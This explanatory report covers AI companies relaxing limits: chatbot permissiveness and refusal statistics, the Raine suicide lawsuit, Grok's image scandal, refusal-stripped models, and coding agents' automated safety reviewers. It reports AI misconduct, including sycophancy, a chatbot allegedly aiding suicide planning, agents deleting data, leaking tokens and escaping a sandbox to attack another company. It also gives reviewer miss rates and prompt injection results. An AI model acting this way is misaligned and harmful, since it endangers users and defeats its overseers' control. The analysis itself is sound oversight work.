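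OpenAI twice delayed adult mode and then shelved it indefinitely in March 2026, after objections from staff, advisers and investors, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI shelves erotic ChatGPT after staff, investors, & advisors revolt* (2026). Android Authority's *OpenAI is retreating from its NSFW chatbot plans* (2026) reported that the company wanted to study the effects of sexually explicit chats and emotional attachment before deciding. TechSpot gave a more commercial explanation, that OpenAI was concentrating on other products, and noted that the company had just closed its video app Sora for the same reason.

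OpenAI held back its adult-content feature despite competition from Elon Musk's xAI, whose chatbot Grok already had looser guardrails and a "Spicy" mode. Investors can evidently favour caution when a feature threatens a company's reputation and promises only part of its revenue. Altman put pressure on the people building the age checks by announcing a launch month before the checks were ready, but OpenAI postponed the launch instead of lowering the standard. *ChatGPT avalia liberar opção de conteúdo para adultos* (Crítica, 2026) reports that by 6 September 2026 the feature still had no launch date and ChatGPT's limits on erotic content remained.

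In August 2026 OpenAI launched a version of ChatGPT for users it identifies as 13 to 17, with stricter limits on subjects such as self-harm, violence and eating disorders. This version is not allowed to suggest that it has personal feelings for the user. *OpenAI built a safer ChatGPT, just not for you* (Elgan, 2026) argued that the launch proved OpenAI could switch off harmful features for everyone and chose not to. That goes too far, because a restriction that suits a 14-year-old may be needless for an adult, but the limit on expressing feelings would arguably protect lonely adults too. In October the child-safety group Common Sense Media tested the teen version, found that it failed in five areas and called it an unacceptable risk (Bonifacic, 2026, *Child safety group calls ChatGPT for Teens an unacceptable risk*).

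### The retirement of GPT-4o

OpenAI announced on 29 January 2026 that it would retire GPT-4o from ChatGPT, and did so on 13 February. The company said only 0.1 percent of users still chose the model on a given day, but given ChatGPT's size, that meant hundreds of thousands of people. Some of them protested, as they had in August. This time OpenAI did not reverse its decision, and ordinary ChatGPT users can no longer select the model.

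Six months later, users this time got two weeks' notice and could adjust the warmth and tone of OpenAI's newer models. Most had already switched by choice, so the company risked far less revenue by refusing to keep GPT-4o. OpenAI attributed the retirement to low use and better successors, and did not cite any new finding that GPT-4o was unsafe. The evidence for removing the model on safety grounds was already available in August 2025.

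### The allegations in *Raine v. OpenAI*

Adam Raine, a 16-year-old from California, died by suicide on 11 April 2025 after months of conversations with GPT-4o. His parents sued OpenAI and Altman on 26 August. In their amended complaint, they allege that OpenAI twice weakened ChatGPT's suicide safeguards to keep users engaged.

Adam's family says that when ChatGPT launched in 2022, it refused outright to answer questions about self-harm. On 8 May 2024, five days before GPT-4o's release, OpenAI instead told it to give users a space "to feel heard and understood" and not to change or quit the conversation, though it was still not to encourage or enable self-harm. On 12 February 2025, according to the family, OpenAI removed suicide and self-harm from its list of disallowed content and told the model to "take extra care in risky situations". They say Adam's use then rose from a few dozen chats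 a day in January to more than 300 a day by April, and messages containing self-harm language increased tenfold.

OpenAI publishes the instructions that govern its models, so anyone can check their wording, but its motive for changing them is harder to establish. A company could let a model discuss suicide, to avoid abandoning someone in distress, while still forbidding it to explain methods. The family acknowledges in its filing that the instructions for GPT-4o still told it to refuse self-harm requests and offer crisis resources. The loosening was premature if OpenAI made it because refusals shortened conversations, but it was a recalibration if clinicians advised it and OpenAI tested how the model would behave in long conversations. Internal records from 2024 and 2025 could show which it was.

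The timing is weaker evidence than the family suggests. A teenager whose distress was deepening might have used ChatGPT more anyway. By the family's own account, ChatGPT was already discussing suicide methods with him in January, before the second change. The May 2024 change came before all of these conversations, so it is harder to rule out as an influence.

The complaint also alleges that OpenAI's monitoring software flagged 377 of Adam's messages for self-harm, 23 of them with more than 90 percent confidence, but that its systems never stopped a conversation. Automatically ending a conversation might have left him more isolated, but OpenAI could also have alerted a human reviewer, which the family alleges it had the means to do.

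The family also alleges that Altman brought GPT-4o's launch forward to 13 May 2024, a day before Google was due to present its new Gemini model, and overruled safety staff who wanted more time. Citing press reports, they say that OpenAI compressed months of planned safety evaluation into one week. If a court finds this to be true, it would be a clear case of a company under competitive pressure releasing a model to meet a launch date instead of waiting until it met a trust criterion.

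Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Hit With Suit From Family of Teen Who Died by Suicide* (2025) noted that OpenAI published a post on the day the family sued. In the post, OpenAI acknowledged that its safeguards were more reliable in short exchanges and could degrade in long ones. For example, ChatGPT might correctly suggest a hotline at first but give an unsafe answer many messages later. Microsoft had capped Bing's conversations two and a half years earlier because long ones confused a related model. OpenAI's admission supports the claim that GPT-4o's safeguards could fail in conversations like Adam's, but not the claim that OpenAI weakened them for profit.

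### OpenAI's answer and the state of the case

OpenAI denied responsibility in November 2025, telling the court that Adam's misuse of ChatGPT had caused the harm (Kang, 2025, *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Can't Be Blamed For Teen's Suicide*). ChatGPT's terms forbid teenagers from using it without a parent's consent, and forbid anyone from bypassing its protections or using it for self-harm. According to Lawler of The Verge, OpenAI also invoked Section 230, a federal law that generally shields online services from liability for what other people post. How far that law covers text generated by a company's own model is disputed.

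OpenAI added that Adam had depression and suicidal thoughts before he used ChatGPT and was taking a medication that could worsen them, according to *OpenAI claims teen circumvented safety features before suicide that ChatGPT helped plan*. Jay Edelson, the family's lawyer, replied that the company had no explanation for the last hours of Adam's life, when ChatGPT offered to write a suicide note. Earlier illness could weaken the claim that ChatGPT caused his death. But it does not explain why OpenAI changed its instructions, since those safeguards exist to protect vulnerable users.

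No trial has tested either account. On 3 February 2026 a judge grouped the case with 11 others and paused them all until a trial judge could take over, according to San Francisco Superior Court's *ChatGPT Product Liability Cases* (2026). OpenAI supported grouping the cases, and Adam's father opposed it. In August Judge Ethan Schulman approved a team of lawyers to lead the plaintiffs' side, according to MLex's *San Francisco judge approves leadership team for ChatGPT product liability cases* (2026). By 1 December the group had grown to 33 cases, according to Focal News' *Lebanese Family Joins San Francisco Lawsuit Against OpenAI Over Teen's Suicide* (2026), and there was no reported ruling on whether OpenAI is liable.

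State governments have made related accusations in lawsuits against OpenAI. Florida sued in June 2026, and eight attorneys general sued on 14 October. Bernard and Hendrix (2026), in *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI*, explain that the eight states mainly accuse the company of making unfounded claims of safety. The states also cite its models' flattery and imitation of human emotion as evidence that it manipulated users to increase engagement. These claims too remain allegations, and because the eight states share lawyers and much of the text of their complaints, their suits are not independent assessments of the evidence.

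Much in the California cases depends on whether ChatGPT counts as a product. OpenAI argues that it is a service, so product liability law would not apply. If the courts decide it is a product, the families' strict-liability claims would require them to prove that ChatGPT was defective and caused the harm, but not that OpenAI was careless or put engagement ahead of safety.

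## Whether less restricted AI models win users and revenue

A company that gives way to complaints, as Microsoft and OpenAI did, usually assumes that a looser product will sell better. That assumption combines three claims, and each needs its own kind of evidence:

- People prefer a permissive answer to a refusal. An experimenter can test this by showing them both.
- People change products to get permissive answers. To test this, someone has to follow the same users for months and record where they go after a refusal.
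- Those users earn the developer money. This depends on what they pay, minus the cost of serving them and of any lawsuits, lost advertisers and lost cautious customers.

Researchers have good evidence that people prefer permissive answers, weak evidence that they switch models to get them, and very little evidence on whether offering such answers is profitable.

### What people choose between two answers

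Chatbot Arena is a website where people type a request, read answers from two unnamed models and vote for the better one. Pasch (2025), in *LLM Content Moderation and User Satisfaction*, analysed nearly 50,000 of these comparisons, using a classifier to find refusals. Kireyev (2026) reports in *RAW* that refusing on ethical grounds cut an answer's chance of winning from 36 percent to 8 percent. Even ordinary answers win less than half the time, partly because voters can declare a tie.

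Part of the gap may come from the requests themselves, because both models may refuse a dangerous request, and then neither is likely to win. Pasch also found that voters penalised a refusal less when the request was highly sensitive, such as one involving illegal content, and when the refusal was detailed and fitted the context.

How a model declines a request strongly affects how users react. In *Let Them Down Easy!* (Zheng, Hu and colleagues, 2025), 480 participants evaluated 3,840 pairs of requests and replies. Replies that gave general information but left out actionable details cut negative reactions by more than half compared with flat refusals, and people's reasons for asking made almost no difference. A developer may therefore be able to satisfy many of the users who complain about refusals without releasing the dangerous part of an answer.

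People can also prefer answers that are bad for them. *When AI Says "I Am Unable to Answer"* (2026) found that participants were more satisfied with made-up answers than with refusals, though they liked genuine answers best. Explaining occasional refusals raised satisfaction with them from 1.23 to 1.91, but people who received explained refusals were still slightly less satisfied overall than people who received no refusals. A developer that trained its model only to maximise satisfaction would reward it for inventing answers.

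Flattery also appeals to users. *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (Cheng et al., 2025) found that 11 leading models affirmed users' actions 50 percent more than humans did, even when users described manipulating or deceiving someone. In two preregistered experiments with 1,604 participants, some of whom discussed a real conflict from their own lives with a model, participants rated flattering replies as higher in quality, trusted the flattering model more and said they were more willing to use it again. The experiments didn't test whether they actually returned, but users of a real product, in OpenAI's earlier A/B test of its flattering GPT-4o update, also seemed to like the flattering model.

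### Whether refusals drive people away

Kireyev, a researcher at the London School of Economics, measured what people did after a refusal rather than how they voted. A language model's output is partly random, so it may refuse a request in one conversation and answer an almost identical one in another. Kireyev searched public conversation logs for such cases and checked whether the user sent another message. Because chance plays a large part in who gets a refusal, the comparison resembles an experiment, although it still relies on statistical adjustments for differences between requests.

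The logs covered 15 models in 19 samples, 13 of which allowed a precise estimate. In seven of the 13, a refusal lowered the chance that the user would send another message by 3 to 17 percentage points. In the other six, it had no clear effect. People who make risky requests tend to have shorter conversations anyway, so accounting for what users had asked sometimes changed the estimate a great deal. Users of Koala-13b, an early open model, were 21 points less likely to continue after a refusal, but when Kireyev made this adjustment, the gap shrank to about 3 points, which is small enough to be chance.

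The penalty for a refusal also depends on who receives it. GPT-4o lost 7.6 points per refusal in a sample of general traffic and 2.9 points in a sample weighted towards risky requests. Some people try again. In the risky sample for GPT-3.5 Turbo, 78 percent of the non-blank messages that followed a refusal repeated or escalated the refused request. A company that judged its product by message counts would record these frustrated users as engaged.

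These results don't measure whether people switch products. Users may abandon a conversation and still return later, or keep arguing and eventually cancel. The logs also came from research platforms that attract enthusiasts and testers, so Kireyev warns against applying the figures to consumer products.

Kireyev and Vitorino (2025), in *User preferences for large language model refusals*, used votes from the Arena site to build a statistical model of how people choose between AI models when some may refuse. Proprietary models gave better answers and held larger shares, but their stricter policies let weaker open-source models compete for risky requests. If every model had to follow the same policy, the proprietary ones could gain share. In this analysis, the large companies lose some customers by being stricter but keep their lead. However, the voters were comparing answers on a website and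 did not have to cancel a subscription or move their work to switch models.

### Grok before and after the image scandal

Grok, from Elon Musk's xAI, is the most prominent chatbot with loose limits. *Hermes 4 Technical Report* (2025) reports how models handled 166 requests of kinds they usually refuse. Grok 4 scored 51.3 and GPT-5 scored 11.3, where a higher score mostly means fewer refusals. Yet ChatGPT, with GPT-5 as its main model, had about 800 million weekly users that autumn, while Grok ended the year with 89 million monthly users. Permissiveness is not the main reason people choose a chatbot, though it may have won Grok some of its users.

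In late 2025 and early 2026, people used Grok to make sexualised images of real women and, in some cases, children. Many of the images appeared on X, the social network owned by Grok's developer, xAI. Musk at first joined in, having Grok put his head on a picture of a man in a bikini and calling the result "perfect", according to Masnick and Bode of Techdirt. In January 2026 xAI said it had added measures to block requests for sexualised images of real people, Satter, Wang and Dastin of Reuters reported. The company has also put some of Grok's adult features behind a paywall, according to PC Gamer.

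SpaceX bought xAI in February 2026 and offered its own shares to the public in June. SpaceX's *Free Writing Prospectus* (2026) gives user numbers from either side of the January restrictions:

| Monthly users | 31 December 2025 | 31 March 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Grok's AI features | 89 million | 117 million |
| Grok and X combined | 520 million | 550 million |
| Share of the combined total using Grok | 17% | 21% |

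Grok's user numbers grew by 31 percent during the quarter in which xAI tightened its limits. The restrictions evidently did not cause a collapse, but they may have slowed growth. The scandal also gave Grok enormous publicity. Use could have surged in early January and fallen after the restrictions, and the totals for the two dates would not show it.

The way SpaceX counts users makes the figures harder to interpret. It counts anyone who used a Grok feature at least once in 30 days, so a person who asked Grok to explain a single post on X counts as much as someone who used it every day. X also shows Grok to hundreds of millions of people who came for something else. SpaceX describes its monthly totals as estimates.

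The restrictions were also partial, so the figures compare a very permissive product with a somewhat less permissive one. According to PC Gamer, Musk said in March that Grok's image generator allowed anything that was allowed in an R-rated film. IBTimes UK's *Grok Continues Hosting Sexualised Deepfakes of Famous Women Months After xAI Pledge* (2026) described explicit material still on the platform in June.

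Adult content seems to account for much of what people do with Grok. Bell (2026), in *The most popular Grok feature is, apparently, exactly what you think*, cites a report that such uses make up "well over half" of its traffic. This is the best sign that loose limits increase use, but traffic is a poor guide to the number of customers, because a small group that generates images all day can produce more traffic than a large group that asks a few questions.

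### What Grok earns

Grok had 1.9 million paying subscribers at the end of March 2026, or 1.6 percent of its users by Fortune's (2026) calculation. About 5 percent of ChatGPT's users paid in 2025. Another 4.4 million people paid for X, and some of them may have done so partly for Grok. Counting all of them would raise Grok's share to 5.4 percent, so the true figure is somewhere between 1.6 and 5.4 percent. Even the highest estimate is no evidence that a less restricted chatbot is unusually good at turning users into customers.

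If all 1.9 million subscribers paid the lowest US price of $10 a month, Grok subscriptions would bring in $228 million a year. The actual figure depends on how many subscribers have more expensive plans, discounts or lower prices abroad. The SpaceX division that includes Grok and X had revenue of $3.2 billion in 2025 and an operating loss of $6.4 billion. Its revenue in the first quarter of 2026 was $818 million, about a quarter of the 2025 total, even though Grok had nearly a third more users than at the end of December.

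Subscription revenue from Grok and X rose by $177 million in that quarter, while advertising sales fell by $100 million, according to *SpaceX Listed Grok's 'Spicy' Mode as a Risk in Its IPO Filing*, askhoma's copy of a WIRED article. Neither figure is enough to show whether looser limits increase revenue. SpaceX blamed the fall in advertising on an overhaul of its advertising tools, which may be true even if the scandal also put advertisers off. Some of the new subscription revenue may have come from restricting the feature to subscribers, since a paywall reduces the number of people who can use a feature but gives those who want it a reason to pay.

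The legal costs could exceed the gains. SpaceX has reserved more than $500 million for possible litigation losses, according to the OECD's *SpaceX Faces Legal and Reputational Fallout Over Grok AI's Explicit Content* (2026), another machine-written entry in its incident database. That is more than two years of subscription revenue at the $10 price, though the reserve may also cover unrelated lawsuits. Ireland's data protection regulator opened an investigation in February 2026, and Satter and colleagues raised the possibility of regulators barring the company from some markets.

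Heavy use can lose a company money. In November 2026, users of xAI's Grok Bot complained that the company had cut their usage limits, and Musk replied that the earlier costs were unsustainable, according to TechSpot's *Grok Bot users accuse xAI of an "indirect rug pull"* (2026).

Some of Grok's customers object to its limits. In *'I Want Everything Completely Uncensored'*, Novak (2026) obtained complaints about Grok that people had sent to the Federal Trade Commission, the American consumer protection agency. One complainant wrote that a bank had granted a full refund because of a "mass cancellation". One angry customer's account can't show how many people left or how many joined in the same month.

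SpaceX's future accounts will be even less informative about Grok. Anthropic has agreed to pay the company $15 billion a year for computing capacity, according to Morningstar's *A deleted disclosure in SpaceX's IPO filing*. That is $3.75 billion a quarter, more than four times the whole AI division's revenue in the first quarter of 2026. Readers who see the division's revenue rise could easily credit Grok with money that came from a stricter competitor.

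### Character.AI and Abliteration

Character.AI runs a service where people talk to invented characters. In October 2025, while facing lawsuits over harm to teenagers, it announced it would end open-ended chats for users under 18. It first limited them to two hours a day and completed the ban by 25 November. The company had about 20 million monthly users and said fewer than 10 percent of them gave an age under 18. On those figures, it risked losing at most about 2 million users, and it accepted that some would leave.

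The number of accounts would be a poor measure of how much business Character.AI lost because of the ban. Teenagers who had claimed to be adults could have stayed unless the company's age checks caught them, and those who kept their accounts might have used them far less. Time spent, subscriptions and advertising revenue, separated by age, would be better measures. The company also faced lawsuits, so the ban could have been a sound commercial decision even if the company lost every teenage user.

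Time spent on companion apps is also an imperfect measure of demand. Kireyev cites experiments by De Freitas and colleagues (2025), who found that emotionally manipulative replies to a user's goodbye increased engagement afterwards. A company that removed such replies would see use fall, though its customers might not have wanted to stay.

The start-up Abliteration tests whether people will pay for a model only because its refusals have been removed. Its August 2026 release is based on Z.ai's GLM-5.3, a Chinese open-weight model. Abliteration finds and removes the internal mechanism that produces refusals, and says the model's reasoning and coding abilities are unchanged. Wright reports that the product still will not write text describing child sexual abuse or self-harm, and that it cannot make images or video.

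Abliteration seems to be aiming at developers annoyed by stricter companies, especially people who test computer systems for weaknesses. The company's existence shows only that its founders expect a market, and Wright's profile gives no revenue or customer numbers. Even good sales figures would be an ambiguous measure of demand for less restricted models, because anyone with the skill can strip the refusals from an open-weight model without paying Abliteration. Its revenue could understate that demand, or it could mostly reflect the convenience of having someone else run the models.

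### Customers who prefer restraint

Businesses show little sign of preferring the least restricted AI models. Fortune reported that Ramp, which tracks businesses' spending on AI, put the share of business adoption held by xAI, the maker of Grok, at 3 percent. A firm is responsible for what its chatbot tells customers, so a model's reputation for explicit images is a drawback. But businesses also choose models for their coding ability, security and fit with existing software, so xAI's share might be the same if Grok refused requests as often as GPT-5 does.

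Claude gained consumer users after Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon over military use. At the end of February 2026, its app became the top free app in Apple's US App Store. Many people said online that they were leaving ChatGPT to protest OpenAI's military deal. This is some of the clearest evidence that a company can attract users by refusing to loosen a constraint.

Claude's App Store ranking is weaker evidence that people will accept constraints on themselves. Anthropic's restrictions applied to the military, so people who downloaded Claude that weekend gave up nothing and could enjoy supporting the company's position. The dispute had also made Anthropic a top news story, three weeks after the company advertised during the Super Bowl. App Store rankings reflect recent downloads, not how many of the new users were still using Claude in the summer or how many paid.

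### What a clean experiment would need

Grok refuses less than ChatGPT, but it also differs in model, price, app and reputation, so comparing the two doesn't isolate the effect of refusals. An experiment would have to hold everything else constant. Abliteration's product makes this nearly possible, because GLM-5.3 exists both with and without its refusals. A hosting company could offer the two versions at the same price under neutral names, assign new customers to one at random, and compare how many were still paying after three months. It would also have to check that removing the refusals had left the model's other abilities intact.

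A large developer could run a similar test by giving two groups of subscribers the same model with different classifier settings. Kireyev explains that few companies do this because the looser setting would mean deliberately answering risky requests they would otherwise refuse, and because firms that build products on another company's model usually can't adjust its refusals. A developer could avoid much of the ethical problem by loosening the setting only for kinds of requests that reviewers had already judged harmless.

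Such a test would need many subscribers, but a large company would have enough. Suppose 5 percent of subscribers cancel each month and fewer false positives would lower this to 4.5 percent. The developer would need about 28,000 subscribers in each group to have an 80 percent chance of detecting the difference. It would then have to weigh the subscriptions saved against the extra computing costs and any additional misses.

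To make a comparison, outsiders have to wait for an accident or a rule that affects some users and not others. xAI has said that it blocks sexualised images of real people in places where they are illegal, which could provide one. If use grew by 10 percent in countries with the block and by 25 percent in countries without it, the block would appear to have reduced growth by 15 percentage points. That inference would hold only if use had been growing at the same rate in both groups of countries beforehand and the scandal had received similar attention in each. Checking this would require daily figures for each country from an independent source, but SpaceX's prospectus gives worldwide totals for two dates three months apart.

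## How coding agents came to act with fewer human approvals

Anthropic and OpenAI have published more measurements about loosening limits for coding agents than for chatbots. The main limit on coding agents is the approval prompt. When a programmer asks an agent to fix a bug, the agent shows her the file change it wants to make or the command it wants to run, and waits for her to accept. If she refuses, it has to find another way or ask her what she wants.

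Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, originally needed the user's approval before every file change and command, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code* (2026). OpenAI's Codex relies more on a sandbox, a walled-off part of the computer. By default, Codex can read files, edit a chosen folder and run commands inside the sandbox without approval, but it needs approval for anything outside, such as connecting to the internet. Unlike an approval prompt, a sandbox limits the damage even when nobody is paying attention.

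### From single approvals to unattended runs

Answering approval prompts is tedious, and users soon found ways to get fewer of them. Many wrote allow rules, which let the agent run certain commands without asking. A narrow rule, such as one that permits only the project's own tests, carries little risk, but most rules were much broader. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that by June 2026, 49.5 percent of people using the command-line version had written an allow rule for commands. Five percent allowed any command, and another 43 percent had rules so broad that they had the same effect. A quarter of interactive sessions started in a mode that skips permission checks.

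*Codex CLI Approval Modes and Sandbox Security Model* (Vaughan, 2026) describes three settings that users could choose from before mid-2025 to limit what Codex could do. The strictest let Codex read files but not change them, and the loosest let it edit files and run commands inside the sandbox with few or no prompts. In September 2025, OpenAI released GPT-5-Codex, which it had trained partly for "independently powering through long, complex tasks" (OpenAI, *Introducing upgrades to Codex*, 2025). Such a model is much less useful if it has to stop every few minutes and wait for a person's approval.

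In 2026, both companies began to replace the person with a second AI model that reviews the agent's actions:

| Date in 2026 | Change |
|---|---|
| 24 March | Anthropic releases auto mode, its automated reviewer, as a preview for Claude Code |
| Late April | OpenAI releases Auto-review for Codex |
| 10 July | Anthropic opens auto mode to all Claude Code users |
| 14 August | Auto mode becomes the default for new Claude Code sessions on most individual and team plans |
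| Late October | Anthropic starts to make it the default in most other Claude apps |

OpenAI has been slower to change its default. *Codex CLI v0.147.0* (Vaughan, 2026) reports that an August release of Codex added an option to hand approvals to the automated reviewer and retired the old "full-auto" option. But OpenAI's documentation still lists the user as the default reviewer. Claude Code users can go back to approving actions themselves.

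Some companies now run agents unattended. Nuro, which develops self-driving technology, has research agents that work overnight and leave finished code for people to review in the morning. When Claude Code runs without a user to ask, it stops if its reviewer keeps blocking it.

### How much a prompt protects

In March 2026, Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reported that users accepted 93 percent of permission prompts, and by August the company's figure was 97 percent. These numbers suggest that users click without reading but don't prove it, because most of the commands are probably harmless.

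The rate at which people accept approval prompts does not show how many dangerous commands they stop. Suppose a team's agents produce 10,000 prompts, 20 of them for dangerous commands, and the team accepts 97 percent. The 300 prompts it refuses could include all 20 dangerous commands if its members read every prompt carefully, but would include fewer than one on average if they refuse at random. Finding out how well the team does requires planting dangerous commands and counting how many of them its members refuse.

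Anthropic commissioned this experiment with 1,053 paid professional testers, who knew they were being evaluated but not what for. Partway through each session, the experimenters replaced the text of one approval prompt with a clearly dangerous command, which never ran. Only 143 testers (13.6 percent) refused it. At that rate, the team in the example would stop about 3 of its 20 dangerous commands.

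The testers also refused fewer dangerous commands as a session went on, from about 17 percent early on to about 5 percent after 50 or more prompts. This decline is called approval fatigue, and it means that asking people to approve harmless commands can make them less safe. People may pay more attention to larger and rarer decisions. Users reject 39 percent of the plans Claude presents for approval, compared with 3 percent of individual actions, though some of the plan rejections probably reflect disagreement about the design rather than closer reading.

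Even careful programmers tend to check an agent's code more closely than the actions it took to produce that code. CodeReport Global's *AI Coding Agent Permissions* (2026) cites a survey of 203 people who use coding agents. Among those who carefully reviewed most or all of the code, 61 percent said they often approved at least one kind of action without close review. Reviewing the code can miss a harmful action, because an agent can send a password to the wrong server and still produce good code.

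People also hand over more control as they gain experience. The Greek Courier's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) reproduces an Anthropic study in which long-standing users of Claude Code were more likely than new ones to let it run without any manual approval. Anthropic interpreted this as a "steady accumulation of trust", but acknowledged that some users may have been changing a strict default to suit their preferences. Even when users do trust the agent more, they base that trust on their own use of it without problems, which is weak evidence about rare failures.

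The study also concluded that models can handle more autonomy than people give them. That may be true of their ability to finish long tasks, but an agent that can work unaided for five hours may still delete the wrong database during that time.

OpenAI found similar habits among its own staff. *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) describes how frustrated users switch off the sandbox, write overly broad rules or approve commands they don't understand. A strict limit may therefore protect users less than a looser one if it annoys them enough.

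### How the automated reviewers work

Claude Code's auto mode lets the agent read files and edit them inside the project without review, because reading changes nothing and a programmer can usually undo an edit. Most other actions go to a classifier, which receives the user's requests and the agent's proposed actions but not the agent's explanations, since these could sway it towards a bad decision. A quick first check errs towards blocking. If it flags an action, a slower check reviews it, and if that check flags it too, the action is blocked and the agent has to look for a safer way. After three blocks in a row, or 20 in a session, Claude Code goes back to asking the user for approval.

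Codex still runs in a sandbox, and a separate agent reviews only its requests to act outside it. Trębacz and colleagues illustrate the effect with 10,000 actions from OpenAI's internal use, of which 9,280 stayed inside the sandbox and needed no approval. The reviewer approved 713 of the other 720 and refused 7. Codex found a safer alternative in four of those seven cases and stopped to ask the user in the other three, whereas without the reviewer the user would have had to answer all 720 requests.

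The two companies have published these miss rates for their reviewers:

| Reviewer | Test | Misses |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Code auto mode | 52 real actions that went beyond what the user wanted | 17% |
| Claude Code auto mode | 1,000 artificial attempts to leak data | 5.7% |
| Claude Code auto mode | The dangerous commands shown to the paid testers | 11% |
| Codex Auto-review | Artificial cases of an agent exceeding its instructions | 9.7% |
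| Codex Auto-review | Artificial cases of an agent following an attacker's hidden instructions | 0.7% |

The companies used different tests, so the table can't show which reviewer is better. The last figure is also the most favorable one available, because it covers only three kinds of attack. With deletion and tampering included, the miss rate is 9.8 percent, though OpenAI says most of those misses were not serious.

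The 17 percent figure comes closest to measuring ordinary use, but it is based on only 52 cases, so the true rate could plausibly be anywhere between about 9 and 30 percent. It is also partly the result of a choice to block fewer harmless actions. The quick check alone missed 6.6 percent of harmful actions and wrongly blocked 8.5 percent of harmless ones. Adding the slower check cut the false positives to 0.4 percent but raised the misses to 17 percent. Anthropic published both error rates, so its customers can judge whether the tradeoff was worth it.

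Anthropic later hired Apollo Research, a British AI safety company, to attack the reviewer with artificial examples. After Anthropic strengthened the reviewer, its miss rate on those attacks fell from 12 to 7 percent.

### Whether a tired human is the right comparison

An automated reviewer that misses one harmful action in six may still miss fewer than the person it replaces. In Anthropic's experiment, auto mode blocked 937 of the 1,053 dangerous commands, while the testers refused 143. Auto mode blocked 800 commands that the testers had approved. The testers refused only 6 of the 116 that auto mode allowed, so a tester checking after it would have caught about one in twenty of its misses.

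Anthropic also changed its position as its evidence grew. In March it wrote that auto mode was "arguably a regression" for someone who carefully approves every action, and recommended it mainly to people who had already turned the checks off. It made auto mode the default only after the experiment with the testers. Its criterion was that auto mode should be at least as safe as an average user clicking through prompts. This looks more like recalibration than premature relaxation.

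However, the experiment favoured the classifier because the planted commands were clearly dangerous, whereas real harm often depends on what the user meant. In most of the real misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier had detected the danger but wrongly treated it as something the user had agreed to. A programmer who tells an agent to "clean up the PR" (a proposed code change) knows whether she meant it to overwrite the project's history. The testers had no such knowledge, and nothing of their own to lose, because they were not working on their own projects.

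Anthropic's evidence from real use is harder to interpret. Among sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged for review, serious harm that the user had not explicitly asked for appeared in 6.3 percent of those with manual approval and 2.4 percent of those in auto mode. These are shares of flagged sessions, not of all sessions, so auto mode could have the lower percentage and still produce harm more often. For example, if the systems had flagged 100 of 10,000 manual sessions and 300 of 10,000 auto sessions (invented numbers), those percentages would mean about six harmful manual sessions and seven harmful auto ones. People may also choose different modes for different kinds of work.

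In another test, Trajectory Labs tried prompt injection attacks, which hide instructions in a web page or file that the agent reads. None of the attacks succeeded against Claude models in auto mode, and 5.83 percent succeeded against OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol under Auto-review. But only 0.09 percent succeeded against Claude with no reviewer, so the models' own resistance explains nearly all of the result. Anthropic commissioned the test, and OpenAI updated Auto-review shortly before Anthropic published it.

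OpenAI's case for Auto-review has a different weakness. Trębacz and colleagues report that the reviewer approved 99.1 percent of requests that users had approved. They present this as a measure of convenience, and it can't be much more than that, because users who approve requests without reading them would agree with almost any permissive reviewer. They also write that growing use inside OpenAI gave the company more confidence in offering the feature widely. Heavy use is some evidence of safety if OpenAI's staff would have noticed failures. Otherwise, it mostly shows that they like fewer interruptions, much as ChatGPT users seemed to like the flattering version of GPT-4o.

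The average distracted user is also a low standard to beat. If a company asked people about far fewer actions and let a sandbox contain the rest, they might refuse more than 13.6 percent of the dangerous ones. Anthropic objects that sandboxes take a lot of upkeep and get in the way of work that needs the internet. OpenAI accepts some of that inconvenience in its own work. *Running Codex safely* describes internal settings that require Codex to stay in the sandbox and to get approval before it contacts unfamiliar sites. OpenAI's customers, however, can choose a Full Access mode that has neither limit.

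Both companies earn more if agents can work longer without stopping. Anthropic says business customers who use auto mode propose about 25 percent more code changes, and it stopped charging most Claude Code subscribers for the extra computing the reviewer uses. This commercial interest is a reason to want someone else to repeat Anthropic's safety tests, though it doesn't make the results wrong.

### Damage and the restrictions that followed

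Anthropic keeps a log of its own agents' misbehaviour. One agent misread an instruction and deleted branches, which are separate lines of work on a project, from a shared server. Another uploaded an engineer's access token, which works like a password, to an internal computing cluster. A third tried to change the structure of a database in live use. Anthropic attributes all three to overeagerness, meaning that the agent went further than the user had intended while trying to finish its task.

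Anthropic used such cases to decide what auto mode should block. A vague request such as "clean up old branches" no longer counts as permission for a mass deletion on a shared server. Auto mode also suspends the broadest allow rules, which would otherwise let the most dangerous commands skip the reviewer. By August Anthropic had added a ban on sending private data to outside services, and users can get around it only by leaving auto mode or running the command themselves. Anthropic had removed most of the approval prompts, but it had also taken away some permissions that users had granted.

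Anthropic says the new limits have already prevented damage. In one long session, Claude tried to shut down processes across roughly 2,000 units of a computing cluster and prepared deletions that would have ended training jobs on hundreds of chips. Auto mode stopped the commands before they ran.

Outside the companies, most reports of damage come from users. Reward Hacking in the Wild's *Your AIs don't do what you want. This is really bad* has gathered 3,607 public complaints about agents, 622 of which describe destructive actions. An AI model sorted the reports and rated 121 as severe. Nobody has verified them, and they can't be used to calculate a failure rate without knowing how many tasks went well. They do show that destructive mistakes also happen outside the companies.

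Sandboxes can also fail. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) describes how, in July 2026, OpenAI agents taking a cybersecurity test escaped from an offline sandbox and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. An approval step at the edge of the sandbox offers no protection if an agent can leave without asking. OpenAI has since added monitoring that can stop its GPT-6 Astra model partway through a task.

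### Adoption and the outside evidence

According to Anthropic, the share of projects showing signs of coding agents more than doubled between late 2025 and mid-2026 on GitHub, a site where programmers store and share code, and people who use Claude Code spend an average of 20 hours a week with it. One customer, Garner Health, made auto mode the default for all 550 of its employees, which could make auto mode hard to withdraw later.

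Independent evidence has grown more slowly. The AI Agent Index, a Cambridge-led review with data up to the end of 2025, found no disclosed internal safety results for most agents. Claude Code and Codex were two of the four agents with their own safety documents. The University of Cambridge reported that 13 agents had what the researchers call frontier levels of autonomy, and that only four of those disclosed any safety evaluation of the agent itself. Many developers published tests of the underlying model, but those tests can't measure how the model behaves once it has tools, a memory and permission to act.

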